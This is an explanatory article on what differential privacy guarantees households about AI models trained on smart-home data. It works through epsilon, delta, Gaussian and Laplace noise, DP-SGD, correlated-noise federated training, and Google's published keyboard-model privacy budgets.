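# What differential privacy can and cannot promise households about AI models that learn from their data

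## What do AI models learn in a home, and who could learn it from them?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a trained AI model or a published statistic reveals. Whoever trains the model or publishes the statistic enforces the limit by adding a measured amount of random noise. The size of the limit is a number called epsilon. The smaller epsilon is, the less anyone can learn from the result about one person's data.

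Differential privacy is awkward to apply in homes because several people share the same devices, their routines repeat for years, and what one person does often reveals something about another.

For example, two parents, a teenager and a grandmother might share a home with three assistant devices, which answer spoken requests and control lights and locks. The devices are in the kitchen, living room and upstairs hallway. The grandmother is often awake at night, and at three in the morning she asks the hallway device for a light. One such request reveals little, but anyone who can see the pattern over months can learn that someone in the house sleeps badly and is perhaps ill.

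### Models, parameters and gradients

A machine-learning model is a formula that turns an input, such as a sound, into an output, such as the words most likely spoken. The formula contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets using examples. For each example, the computer runs the formula, measures the error in the output and calculates the gradient, a list of how fast the error would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

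Suppose a company trains a toy model to predict whether anyone in a home will ask for a light between two and four in the morning. Its single parameter, w, is the predicted chance, currently 0.02. The true answer, y, is 1 if somebody in a given home asked on a given night and 0 if nobody did. If the error is ½(w − y)², the gradient is w − y. On a night when the grandmother asks for her light, the gradient is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, and a step of one tenth that size raises w from 0.02 to 0.118. If she had slept through, the gradient would have been 0.02 and w would have fallen to 0.018. Her request changes w, and the change remains after the company deletes the recording.

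Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, used it to build HomeLLaMA, an experimental home assistant. They fine-tuned a small add-on to a Meta language model with eight billion parameters, using about 14,000 examples. The training took some eight hours on one graphics card. Each example pairs a household command with the devices it calls for. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, generated the examples from 90 commands that the researchers had picked from a public platform, so the fine-tuned parameters contain no information about the home where the assistant is eventually used.

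### Pooled models, home-adapted models and usage statistics

A pooled model, such as one for speech recognition, is one that a company trains on data from many homes and then gives to all of them. Amazon states in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, its question-and-answer page for customers, that it trains its machine-learning models on people's interactions with Alexa, its voice assistant, because it needs a wide range of accents, vocabularies and room acoustics. Human reviewers check a very small sample. Customers can delete their recordings, but Amazon may keep using the systems it trained on them, as in the toy parameter example. Apple, by contrast, states that it does not use customers' private data or interactions to train its foundation models, the large general models underneath its AI features.

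A home-adapted model learns from a single home and serves that home. It can learn without changing its parameters. HomeLLaMA condenses each conversation into a short profile (the topic, the preference, the command and the plan that the user accepted), stores the profiles in a database in the home, and adds the three most relevant ones to the model's input when a new command comes in. Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that the local model also updates continuously, but the mechanism they describe changes only the profiles. This makes little difference to the grandmother, because a stored note that somebody likes the hallway light dim at three in the morning exposes her as effectively as a parameter would and is much easier to read.

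A model can be "home-adapted" even if the data leave the home. Alexa+, the newest version of Alexa, also adapts to its users. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, if a user mentions liking Thai food in one conversation, Alexa+ can take that into account when the user later asks for restaurants. Amazon ties such information to the customer's account.

Usage statistics are counts and averages that devices send to their maker, such as how many homes used a feature this week or how often it failed. The maker can collect them without training a model. Apple gathers some through Device Analytics, which users opt into, and says it may use "privacy-preserving techniques" to do so, a phrase that could refer to many different methods.

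### What runs on the device and what runs in the cloud

When a maker advertises AI "on the device", it may mean that the device processes data or that it learns from them. A device processes data when it runs a finished model on them, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It learns when the data cause a lasting change to a parameter or a stored profile. Face ID, the face unlock on iPhones and iPads, learns in this sense. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* explains that the phone refines its encrypted mathematical description of the owner's face with use. Much of what home assistants do locally is only processing.

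Amazon's Echo speakers, for example, listen locally for their wake word and then send a recording of the request to Amazon's cloud, where Amazon's software transcribes and answers it. The latest Echo Dot has a new chip for on-device AI, but Amazon (2026) says the chip is used to detect conversation and filter out background noise. Until 28 March 2025, owners of three Echo models in the United States could have the device process their requests without sending the audio anywhere. Amazon withdrew that option, saying in an email reported by Gizmodo that its generative features need the cloud. Customers can still choose to have the recordings deleted after processing.

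Google's assistant, Gemini for Home, also uses cameras. Google's launch post, *Gemini for Home*, describes cameras that write a description of each event, an evening summary called Home Brief, and a search that takes questions such as "What time did the kids get home?" The post does not specify which features run on the camera and which run on Google's servers. Early access began in October 2025. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* describes a later update that lets anything a camera sees trigger a household routine.

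Apple says more explicitly where each step of its 2026 listening features happens. The features run on the newest Apple Watches. Sound Recognition, which picks out sirens, alarms and doorbells, and Live Rewind, which shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text, both run on the watch and the paired iPhone. Siri Recap, which takes notes on the wearer's conversations through the day, also uses Apple's servers. The iPhone transcribes the speech, condenses the text to less than half its length and sends the result to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers that write the summary and, according to Apple, store nothing. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) found the feature still in beta testing on 20 November. Apple does not offer Siri Recap to anyone under 18, but if a parent wears the watch at dinner, the notes can still include what a teenager says. The summaries do not label speakers,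 though they may include names mentioned in conversation.

Apple's HomeView, a shared screen for the kitchen or hallway, went on sale on 13 November 2026. Apple states that it recognises up to six people by their faces and uses the messages and calendars of those who have a suitable iPhone or iPad. The same device also controls doorbells, thermostats and smart locks, according to The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026).

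HomeLLaMA keeps more at home than any of these. The model, the profiles and the list of devices stay on a local server. If the user rejects a plan and agrees to ask a cloud model for help, the system strips personal details from the command and sends it in a batch with invented commands.

A household can't easily find out much more than this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 117 academic papers on smart-home privacy with the public documents for 86 commercial devices. The makers wrote mostly about mute buttons, deletion options and local processing, and did not mention the more advanced protections from the academic papers. Because the study recorded only what makers disclose, a company could be using differential privacy without being counted, and a customer reading the same documents would not know.

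### Household inference

A household inference is a conclusion drawn from a model or its outputs about who lives in a home, when they are there, what they do or how they are. In a simple example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks at nine in the evening for a cool living room and the television, and at ten for a check of the locks and a comfortable bedroom. Anyone who sees the two commands can guess that the user watched television for an hour and then went to bed.

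Other inferences need no more than that. Requests that stop for a week suggest an empty house. The grandmother's requests for the hallway light suggest poor sleep, and possibly an illness if they double in a month. *Apple's Audio Intelligence White Paper Details New Ambient Listening AI* (Qureshi, 2026) lists crying babies among the sounds that Apple's watch can recognise. If that alert starts to go off every night, the household probably has a new baby. An unfamiliar voice at breakfast points to a visitor. Some of these guesses will be wrong, and a wrong guess about somebody's health can also do harm. None of them requires a device to have recorded the sensitive fact itself, such as insomnia.

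Researchers group attacks on trained models by what the attacker wants to learn. In membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether particular data, such as the recordings from the grandmother's hallway, were used to train the model. In attribute inference, the attacker uses the model and some known facts about a person to work out an unknown one, such as whether the grandmother gets up at night. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the training data themselves, such as the wording of a request.

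### Who could be looking

The maker usually sees the most. Amazon receives the recordings and transcripts of requests to Alexa, and with Alexa+ it may share relevant information from a customer's interactions with outside developers who provide add-on services. Apple has designed its cloud so that its own staff cannot read what passes through it, and it invites outside experts to inspect the system. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) notes that some of the processing for the new Siri may run in Google's data centres, and that customers largely have to trust Apple until it opens that arrangement to the same inspection.

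Strangers who own the same product also use the pooled model. They never see a recording from the grandmother's hallway, but they can query the model, and if the maker ships it inside the device, a skilled user can copy out its parameters. They can learn about her only from traces her data left in the model, like the one in the toy parameter. Training the pooled model with differential privacy protects most directly against these users, but it does not protect her from a maker that already holds the recordings.

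Another resident needs no technical skill to learn what the system has recorded. A parent can simply ask when the teenager came in. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, household managers decide whether only people whose voices the system recognises can search the video history by voice, or guests and children as well. Conflicts between residents are therefore a separate problem from leaks to strangers, because the person asking is a legitimate user and the product is working as intended.

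Finally, a burglar, a hacker or someone who buys the speaker second-hand can reach whatever the device stores, including any part of the model adapted to the home. Storing data locally keeps it from the maker but exposes it to these people. Amazon warns that deleting data from its cloud may leave data on the Echo itself.

### Why keeping the data at home is not enough

Training a pooled model can reveal what happened in a home even if the recordings never leave it. Companies can train this way using federated learning, in which each device computes a gradient from its own data and sends only that. But sometimes anyone can work backwards from the gradient to the data. In the toy model, the company knows that w was 0.02 because it sent that number out. The hallway device reports a gradient of −0.98. Since the gradient is w − y, the company subtracts and finds y = 1, which means somebody was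 up.

Averaging gradients across homes only partly hides what each one contributed. If a thousand homes each contribute one gradient and the company sees only the mean, the grandmother's request moves the mean by 0.001 and the parameter by 0.0001. An observer who knows what happened in the other 999 homes can still calculate her contribution exactly from the mean, and one who knows most of it can make a better guess than they could without it. A model with billions of parameters also has far more places where a request that no other home makes can leave a distinct trace.

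Differential privacy deals with this by adding a random number to the result, typically much larger than the 0.0001 change her request could have caused. An observer who sees the parameter move then cannot reliably tell whether her request or the noise moved it. Epsilon measures how much the observer can still infer.

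## What exactly does an epsilon promise?

Suppose a company wants to publish how many of 1,000 homes had someone awake at three o'clock last night. Epsilon limits how much any one home's answer can affect the published figure. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, trace the idea to a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. A version with a second parameter, delta, soon followed.

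### The definition

A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Pr stands for probability and e is about 2.718. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal, so the output cannot depend on any home's answer, which makes it useless.

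Neighbouring datasets differ in one protected unit. For now the unit is one home's answer for one night, so D might contain a "yes" from the grandmother's home and D′ a "no", with the other 999 answers unchanged. Protecting a recording, a resident or a whole household instead would change the promise considerably. Some definitions form neighbours by replacing one unit's data, as here, and others by adding or removing the unit. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) explains that the US Census Bureau chose replacement for the 2020 census because it had already published the exact population, 331,449,281. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rates the replacement guarantee as about twice as strong at the same ε.

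The algorithm, which researchers call a mechanism, has to be random. If 99 other homes were awake, a mechanism that reported the exact total would output 100 with probability 1 under D and 0 under D′, and no ε would satisfy the definition. The probabilities in the definition come only from the mechanism's random choices, with the data held fixed, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how many people sleep badly or on what an observer already knows.

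The set S can be any collection of outputs, such as "every total above 101". An observer who concludes that the grandmother was up whenever the total exceeds 101 is using that set, so the limit applies to this rule. It also applies to any other rule, including rules nobody has thought of yet. The limit still holds when the pair is reversed, so a "no" gets the same protection as a "yes".

### Randomised response

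The simplest mechanism runs on the device and randomly flips some answers. When the hallway device reports whether someone was awake at three, it flips the true answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). Kifer and colleagues describe this mechanism using a question about cancer. At ε = 1, the device flips 27% of answers, so it reports "yes" with probability 73% if the grandmother was up and 27% if everyone slept. The ratio of the unrounded probabilities is exactly e. For "no", the two probabilities are swapped and the ratio is the same, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 0, which researchers call pure differential privacy.

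The company can still estimate the total. If people were awake in 100 of the 1,000 homes, it should expect about 73 true "yes" reports and 242 false ones, or 315 in all. If everybody had been asleep, it would expect about 269. Subtracting 269 from 315 leaves 46, and dividing that by 0.46, the difference between the two probabilities, gives 100. Because the flips are random, the estimate is typically off by about 30 homes.

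### The Laplace mechanism

Alternatively, the company can collect the true answers, count them and add noise to the total. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one protected unit can change the result. One home can change the number of wakeful homes by at most 1, so Δ is 1.

The Laplace distribution peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with a density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is the scale. If the true total moves by Δ, the density at any given output changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Setting b = Δ/ε makes that limit e^ε, as the definition requires. When Δ = 1, the published total falls within 3 of the truth 95% of the time with ε = 1, and within 30 with ε = 0.1.

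If the company had counted requests instead of homes, one home could have added twenty to the total on a bad night. The sensitivity would have no limit until the company capped each home's requests. A cap of five would make Δ = 5 and the noise five times as large. The software matters too. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal warn that the textbook way of generating Laplace noise leaves gaps between the numbers a computer can produce, and that a few queries can be enough to exploit them.

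### Central and local noise

At an ε of 1, randomised response gave an error of about 30 homes and the Laplace mechanism gives one of about 1.4. Randomised response has the larger error because it doesn't require households to trust the company. Under local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its own report, so the company never receives a reliable answer from anyone. Under central differential privacy, the company sees every true answer, and the guarantee holds only against people who see the published total.

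With a million homes, the local error grows to about 960, while the central error stays at 1.4. An error of 960 in a million is small enough for most usage statistics, which helps explain why local noise appeals to companies with very many devices. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal name RAPPOR, which Google built to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, as the first widespread use of local noise. Unlike central noise, local noise limits what the company itself can learn about the grandmother.

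### Why later processing costs nothing

The noisy total may come out as 99.4, or even below zero if hardly anyone was awake. The company can round it, replace negative numbers with zero or feed it into another model without weakening the guarantee. To see why, let f be any such step and T any set of final results, and let S be the set of outputs that f turns into a result in T. Then

Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

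= e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

If f is randomized, the inequality holds for each outcome of its random choices, and so also on average. This property, called post-processing, also covers attacks, because an attack is just another f. More computing power or a more capable AI model therefore cannot raise ε. However, the proof requires that f never uses the homes' answers again.

### Epsilon as a limit on the odds

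An observer might know the answers from the other 999 homes and wonder only about the grandmother's. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the output are the earlier odds multiplied by Pr[output given D] / Pr[output given D′]. When δ = 0, that ratio is between e^−ε and e^ε, so the output can raise or lower the odds by at most a factor of e^ε.

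| ε | Odds rise by at most a factor of | A 50% belief rises to at most | A 5% belief rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 28% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98% | 74% |

Randomised response reaches these limits exactly. If an observer first thinks the grandmother was equally likely to be up or asleep, then after seeing a "yes" at ε = 1 they should be 73% sure that she was up.

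Gaboardi, Honaker and colleagues (2018), in *PSI (Ψ)*, used a similar table to help social scientists choose an ε for sensitive datasets. Their table compared an observer's belief about a person with the belief the observer would have held if that person had opted out, and they gave 0.1 as a typical ε. Ponomareva and colleagues, writing about machine learning, consider an ε below ten reasonable and one below one strong. At ε = 10, the odds limit lets a 50% belief rise to 99.995%, so the limit alone offers almost no protection. If ten is defensible, it must be because of the kind of noise used.

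The calculation also assumes that the other answers stay the same whichever version of the grandmother's night is true. That assumption often fails in real households, because one person's bad night can wake another.

### Gaussian noise and the meaning of delta

Model training usually adds Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This noise suits gradients because they are long lists of numbers. The Laplace mechanism must add enough noise to cover the sum of the changes that one unit can make to the list, while the Gaussian mechanism has to cover only the square root of the sum of their squares. If one home shifts 10,000 numbers by 0.01 each, the first measure is 100 and the second is 1.

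The drawback of Gaussian noise is that it satisfies no finite ε when δ = 0. Suppose the true total is 100 if the grandmother was up and 99 if she wasn't, and σ = 1. A published figure of 100 is 1.65 times as likely if she was up. A figure of 105 is about 245 times as likely, and the ratio keeps growing as the figure rises. Such high figures are very rare, and a positive δ allows for them.

δ has to cover only the probability in excess of the e^ε limit, so it can be smaller than the chance that the limit fails to hold. Ponomareva and colleagues describe δ as roughly that chance, but Kifer and colleagues show that this reading is wrong. In the example, an output above 100.5 exceeds the e^ε limit for ε = 1, which happens 31% of the time if the grandmother was up. The smallest δ that satisfies the definition at ε = 1 is 13%, according to the exact formula in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong,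 Roth and Su, 2019).

δ bounds the chance of an output that reveals with certainty which of the two datasets was used. A mechanism that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, satisfies the definition. So does one that publishes a random home's record, provided that δ is at least one over the number of homes, so δ should be far below 1/1,000 here. Gaussian noise causes neither failure, because any output could have come from either dataset, but a reader who sees only the pair (ε, δ) cannot tell that these failures are ruled out. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) makes this criticism of summarizing Gaussian noise with any single pair.

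A widely used formula sets σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, where ln is the natural logarithm. Ponomareva and colleagues restrict it to ε below 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) showed that the formula gives too little noise when ε is large, an error that had spread through the literature.

### Epsilon as a limit on attacks

Another reading of ε works for any δ. The observer picks a rule, such as "if the total is above 101, she was up". The false-positive rate, α, is how often the rule says so when she was asleep, and the true-positive rate is how often it says so when she was up. These are the two probabilities in the definition, with S as the rule's set of outputs. So

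true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · α + δ.

If the observer accepts a false-positive rate α of 1% and δ is negligible, the rule catches at most 2.7% of wakeful nights at ε = 1 and at most 55% at ε = 4. Above ε = 4.6 this limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Applying the definition in reverse gives a second limit, 1 − e^−ε(1 − α − δ), which is just below 100% at these values of ε. According to *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025), detecting one person at ε = 0.1 is at least as hard as telling a coin that lands heads 48% of the time from one that does so 52% of the time.

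### Zero-concentrated differential privacy and μ

For any output y, the privacy loss is the natural logarithm of Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y]. (For continuous noise, densities replace the probabilities.) Pure ε caps the largest loss that could ever occur, however unlikely it is. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proposed zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, which limits how often large losses occur. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring D and D′ and every λ > 1,

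D_λ(M(D) ‖ M(D′)) ≤ ρλ.

The left-hand side is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For distributions P and Q, it equals 1/(λ − 1) times the natural logarithm of the average of (P(y)/Q(y))^(λ−1) over outputs y drawn from P. A larger λ gives more weight to the most revealing outputs, so capping the divergence at every λ forces those outputs to be rare.

Bun and Steinke show that the chance of a loss above ρ + t is then at most e^(−t²/4ρ). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for t gives the conversion

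ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Gaussian noise satisfies zCDP with ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). In the example, where Δ and σ are both 1, ρ is 0.5, and at δ = 0.00001 the conversion gives ε = 5.3. The conversion slightly overestimates ε, which is about 4.4 by the exact formula. Engineers like ρ because it adds up over repeated releases.

For Gaussian noise there is a sharper reading. Dong and colleagues describe the mechanism by μ = Δ/σ, which equals √(2ρ), and work out the best possible attack. A higher total always points more strongly to the grandmother having been up, so the best rule is a threshold. Measured in standard deviations, the output follows a bell curve centred on 0 if she was asleep and on μ if she was up. Write Φ(x) for the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below x, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. A false-positive rate of α puts the threshold at −Φ⁻¹(α), and the true-positive rate is then

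Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ).

With μ = 1 and α = 1%, this comes to 9%. No attack on the published total can do better, even if the observer knows the other 999 answers.

The equation μ = √(2ρ) holds only for Gaussian noise. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) notes that a guarantee in μ always implies one in ρ, but not the reverse.

### How one mechanism can look both weak and strong

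The published total has μ = 1, which gives ε = 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the pair (4.4, 0.00001) alone would allow an attack that catches 80% of wakeful nights, and the looser pair, with ε = 5.3, would allow 99.5%. Both pairs describe the same noise as μ = 1, and with that noise an attack can catch at most 9%.

The discrepancy comes from choosing a tiny δ. Gaussian noise satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and each pair is exact only for observers who tolerate a particular rate of false alarms. The pair (4.4, 0.00001) is exact for an observer who accepts about one false alarm in two million and therefore acts only on extreme outputs, which reveal the most. Applying the same pair to an observer who accepts one false alarm in a hundred treats ordinary outputs as if they revealed just as much.

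This is a partial defence of an ε of ten. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) calculate that, at δ = 0.00001, this ε corresponds to μ = 2 if the noise is Gaussian. An attack with a false-positive rate of 1% then succeeds at most 37% of the time. That is much better protection than 99.995% certainty would suggest, though few people would call it strong privacy.

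### Which number should a company publish?

Gomez and colleagues want companies and researchers to publish μ. They examined the settings behind an image classifier trained at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a false-positive rate of 10%, those two values alone would allow a true-positive rate of 99.95%, but the full analysis limits it to 61%. They also point out that ε values are comparable only at the same δ. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, despite its larger ε.

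*Near-Optimal Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026) describes the μ framework as becoming the accepted state of the art, but Ponomareva and colleagues find that (ε, δ) is still the most commonly reported form, at least for synthetic data.

Others object that μ is on an unfamiliar scale. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ε scale and finds the pure ε that would limit attacks equally well at a stated false-positive rate. For the published total, that ε is 2.2 at a false-positive rate of 1%. The paper's main case is the 2020 US census, whose published ε of 19.61 (at δ = 10⁻¹⁰) had alarmed many people. The equivalent values for the census are 4.25, 2.94 and 3.18 at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

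These numbers are far smaller, but the census guarantee is still not strong. At a 1% false-positive rate, an equivalent ε of 4.25 still permits a true-positive rate of about 70%. Gomez and colleagues put the census algorithm at μ = 2.7 under its August 2022 budget, and Dong and colleagues regard μ = 3 as basically no privacy. The publisher also has to choose the false-positive rate in Terada and colleagues' method, much as it usually chooses δ.

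Kifer and colleagues would rather readers consider the whole (ε, δ) curve, and *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026) has computed one exactly for a census file. A curve loses no information but is harder to interpret and compare. Terada and colleagues note that the official US guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges this drawback.

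*We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with twelve specialists, who broadly agreed that companies should disclose ε, δ and the unit of privacy. They agreed much less on what counts as a normal value for some of the parameters. They also suggested disclosing the choice between central and local noise.

The best way to state the guarantee seems to depend on the mechanism. For a pooled model trained with Gaussian noise, μ is more informative than a single (ε, δ) pair, and a true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate is easier for a household to understand. For a hallway device that flips its answers, ε is already exact and μ would overstate the risk. Randomised response at ε = 1 converts to μ = 1.23, which allows a true-positive rate of up to 14% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the real maximum is 2.7%.

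## How is a model trained so that the guarantee holds, and which budgets are in use?

A company that publishes a total adds noise once. Training a model is harder, because it uses households' data thousands of times and nobody can calculate how far one home might shift the final parameters. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) argues that noise large enough to cover the worst case would ruin the model. Its method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), instead adds noise at every step of training, where limiting one home's contribution is easy. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) still describes DP-SGD as the de facto algorithm for private training.

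### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose 100,000 homes contribute to the toy model from the first section. Its parameter w, the predicted chance of a night-time request for a light, is 0.02, which happens to be the true rate. One step of training then goes like this:

1. The company samples the homes, including each one with a probability of 1%. Say it draws 1,000 homes, among them the grandmother's, and 20 of the 1,000 had a request.
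2. It computes each home's gradient and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit C, here 0.5. The 980 quiet homes have gradients of 0.02, which stay as they are. The 20 wakeful homes have gradients of −0.98, which become −0.5.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, which gives 980 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.5 = 9.6, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 4 the standard deviation is 2. Say the noise comes out as −1.6, so the noisy sum is 8.0.
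4. It divides by 1,000 and moves w by a tenth of the result in the opposite direction, from 0.02 to 0.0192.
5. It adds the privacy loss of this step to a running account, and stops training when the account reaches the budget.

In a real model, the gradient is a list of millions of numbers, and the company clips the length of the whole list, which is the square root of the sum of the numbers' squares.

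Removing the grandmother's home would change the sum by 0.5, a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. For an observer who knows that her home was in the sample, this step therefore has μ = 0.25, which is 1 divided by the noise multiplier.

Clipping also distorts the model. In the example, the unclipped gradients would cancel exactly and keep w at the correct 0.02, but clipping shrinks the gradients from the rare nights when somebody was up, so w drifts down and settles near 0.01. Raising C to 1 would remove the distortion but double the noise.

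Random sampling provides much of the protection. For a training run with a 1% sample at each step, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues calculate an ε of about 1.26 at δ = 0.00001. Each home takes part in about 100 of those steps. If an observer knew which 100, the same noise would give an ε of about 13. Researchers call this reduction in ε "privacy amplification by sampling".

The reported ε also depends on the accounting method. For the same run, the best earlier composition theorem gives an ε of 9.34. Abadi and colleagues get a lower figure with the same noise by tracking how the privacy loss is distributed, much as zCDP does, and converting to ε only at the end.

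The guarantee covers every noisy sum used in training, and the finished model is computed from those sums alone, so the guarantee holds even against someone who has copied all the model's parameters from a smart speaker.

### Why on-device training needed another method

In each round of federated learning, a few thousand devices train the current model briefly and send back the change in its parameters, called an update. To provide differential privacy, each device clips its update and the server adds noise to the sum. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation can also prevent the server from seeing any individual update.

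DP-SGD's privacy accounting assumes random samples, which a server cannot draw from people's phones. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, explain that a phone takes part only when idle, charging and on an unmetered network. An observer who knows when a family charges its phones could guess which training rounds the phones joined. The company would then have to do without amplification, the extra privacy that random sampling provides, and add far more noise.

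*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced an alternative, DP-FTRL (differentially private "follow the regularized leader"). It correlates the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels some of the earlier noise.

This works because a model in training is its starting point plus the running total of all updates so far, so the noise in that total is what matters. With independent noise in each round, the total after 2,047 rounds contains 2,047 draws, and their combined standard deviation is √2,047, or about 45, times that of one draw. DP-FTRL groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024, and adds one draw to each block. Any running total is then the sum of at most 11 blocks. But each update now falls into as many as 11 blocks, so every draw has to be √11 times as large. For a device that takes part once, the noise in the total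 is therefore √11 × √11 = 11 times that of one original draw, compared with 45 times for independent noise.

Blocks are one possible pattern, and matrix factorisation, the newer form of DP-FTRL, searches for a better one. Suppose training has two rounds and the clip limit is 1. The server draws independent noises z₁ and z₂, each with a standard deviation of 1, and adds z₁ in the first round and z₂ − ½z₁ in the second. The noise in the running total is then z₂ + ½z₁, which has a standard deviation of √1.25 ≈ 1.12, compared with √2 ≈ 1.41 if the server added independent noise each round. However, a first-round update becomes easier to detect, because the noise in the second round also depends on z₁. An observer can add half the first noisy result to the second, which cancels z₁ and leaves a second, fainter trace of that update. The sensitivity rises from 1 to √1.25, so all the noise has to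 grow by 12% to keep the same guarantee. The noise in the total then has a standard deviation of 1.25, still below 1.41.

In general, let A be the matrix that turns a list of updates X into running totals. Researchers split A into two factors, A = BC. Training is then equivalent to releasing CX + Z, where Z is independent noise, and they choose C to minimise the product of the noise in the totals and the sensitivity of CX. McMahan and colleagues report that, on one production model for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, switching from blocks to matrix factorisation cut ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with everything else unchanged. That version must store hundreds of noise vectors, each as large as the model, while their own variant, BLT, needs about four. In a test of next-word prediction at ε = 2, BLT was 23.13% accurate, compared with 23.21% for the version that needs more memory and 22.54% for blocks.

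### How participation sets the noise

A device that takes part more than once needs more noise to hide it, and the extra amount depends on the gap between its participations. In the two-round example, a device that joins both rounds leaves traces of 1 and 1½, because the faint second trace of its first update adds to its second update. The sensitivity is √(1 + 2.25) = 1.80. If training had more rounds and the participations were far enough apart that their traces didn't overlap, it would be √2.5 = 1.58. Dong and Ganesh point out that keeping the traces apart also makes the privacy analysis much simpler.

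Google uses a timer on each phone to enforce the gap between the rounds that phone joins. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number of phones limits how long the gap can be. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, the server has used every phone after about 153 rounds, so the gap can't be longer than that. The total number of rounds divided by the gap limits how many times one phone can take part. The following models all used 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7.

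| Keyboard model | Estimated phones | Rounds | Most participations by one phone | Smallest gap in rounds | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 54 | 1.86 |
| German (Germany) | 3.24 million | 930 | 4 | 212 | 0.48 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 526 | 0.35 |
| English (US) | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 371 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 909 | 0.45 |

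Portugal has too few phones. The US model had plenty, but its timer let phones return after 48 hours, compared with 144 hours for the models in Brazil and Spain.

The Spanish model for Spain has the longest public record. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), it became the first production model with a formal guarantee in February 2022, at ρ = 0.81. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) converts that to an ε of 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The model's successor used a longer timer and some initial training on public web text to reach an ε of 5.37, which matrix factorisation then lowered to 3.42. Public text helps because the model then needs about 1,000 fewer rounds on private data.

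By February 2024 Google had more than 30 such keyboard models in use, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. The protected unit was one device. The models for Brazil and for Spanish speakers in Latin America had the lowest ε. For Brazil, Google used more than 12,000 phones in each round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

### Why many participants make privacy cheap

The noise needed to hide one phone's contribution depends on the clip limit, not on how many phones take part. The server then divides the noisy sum by the number of phones, so the noise in the average shrinks as more phones take part.

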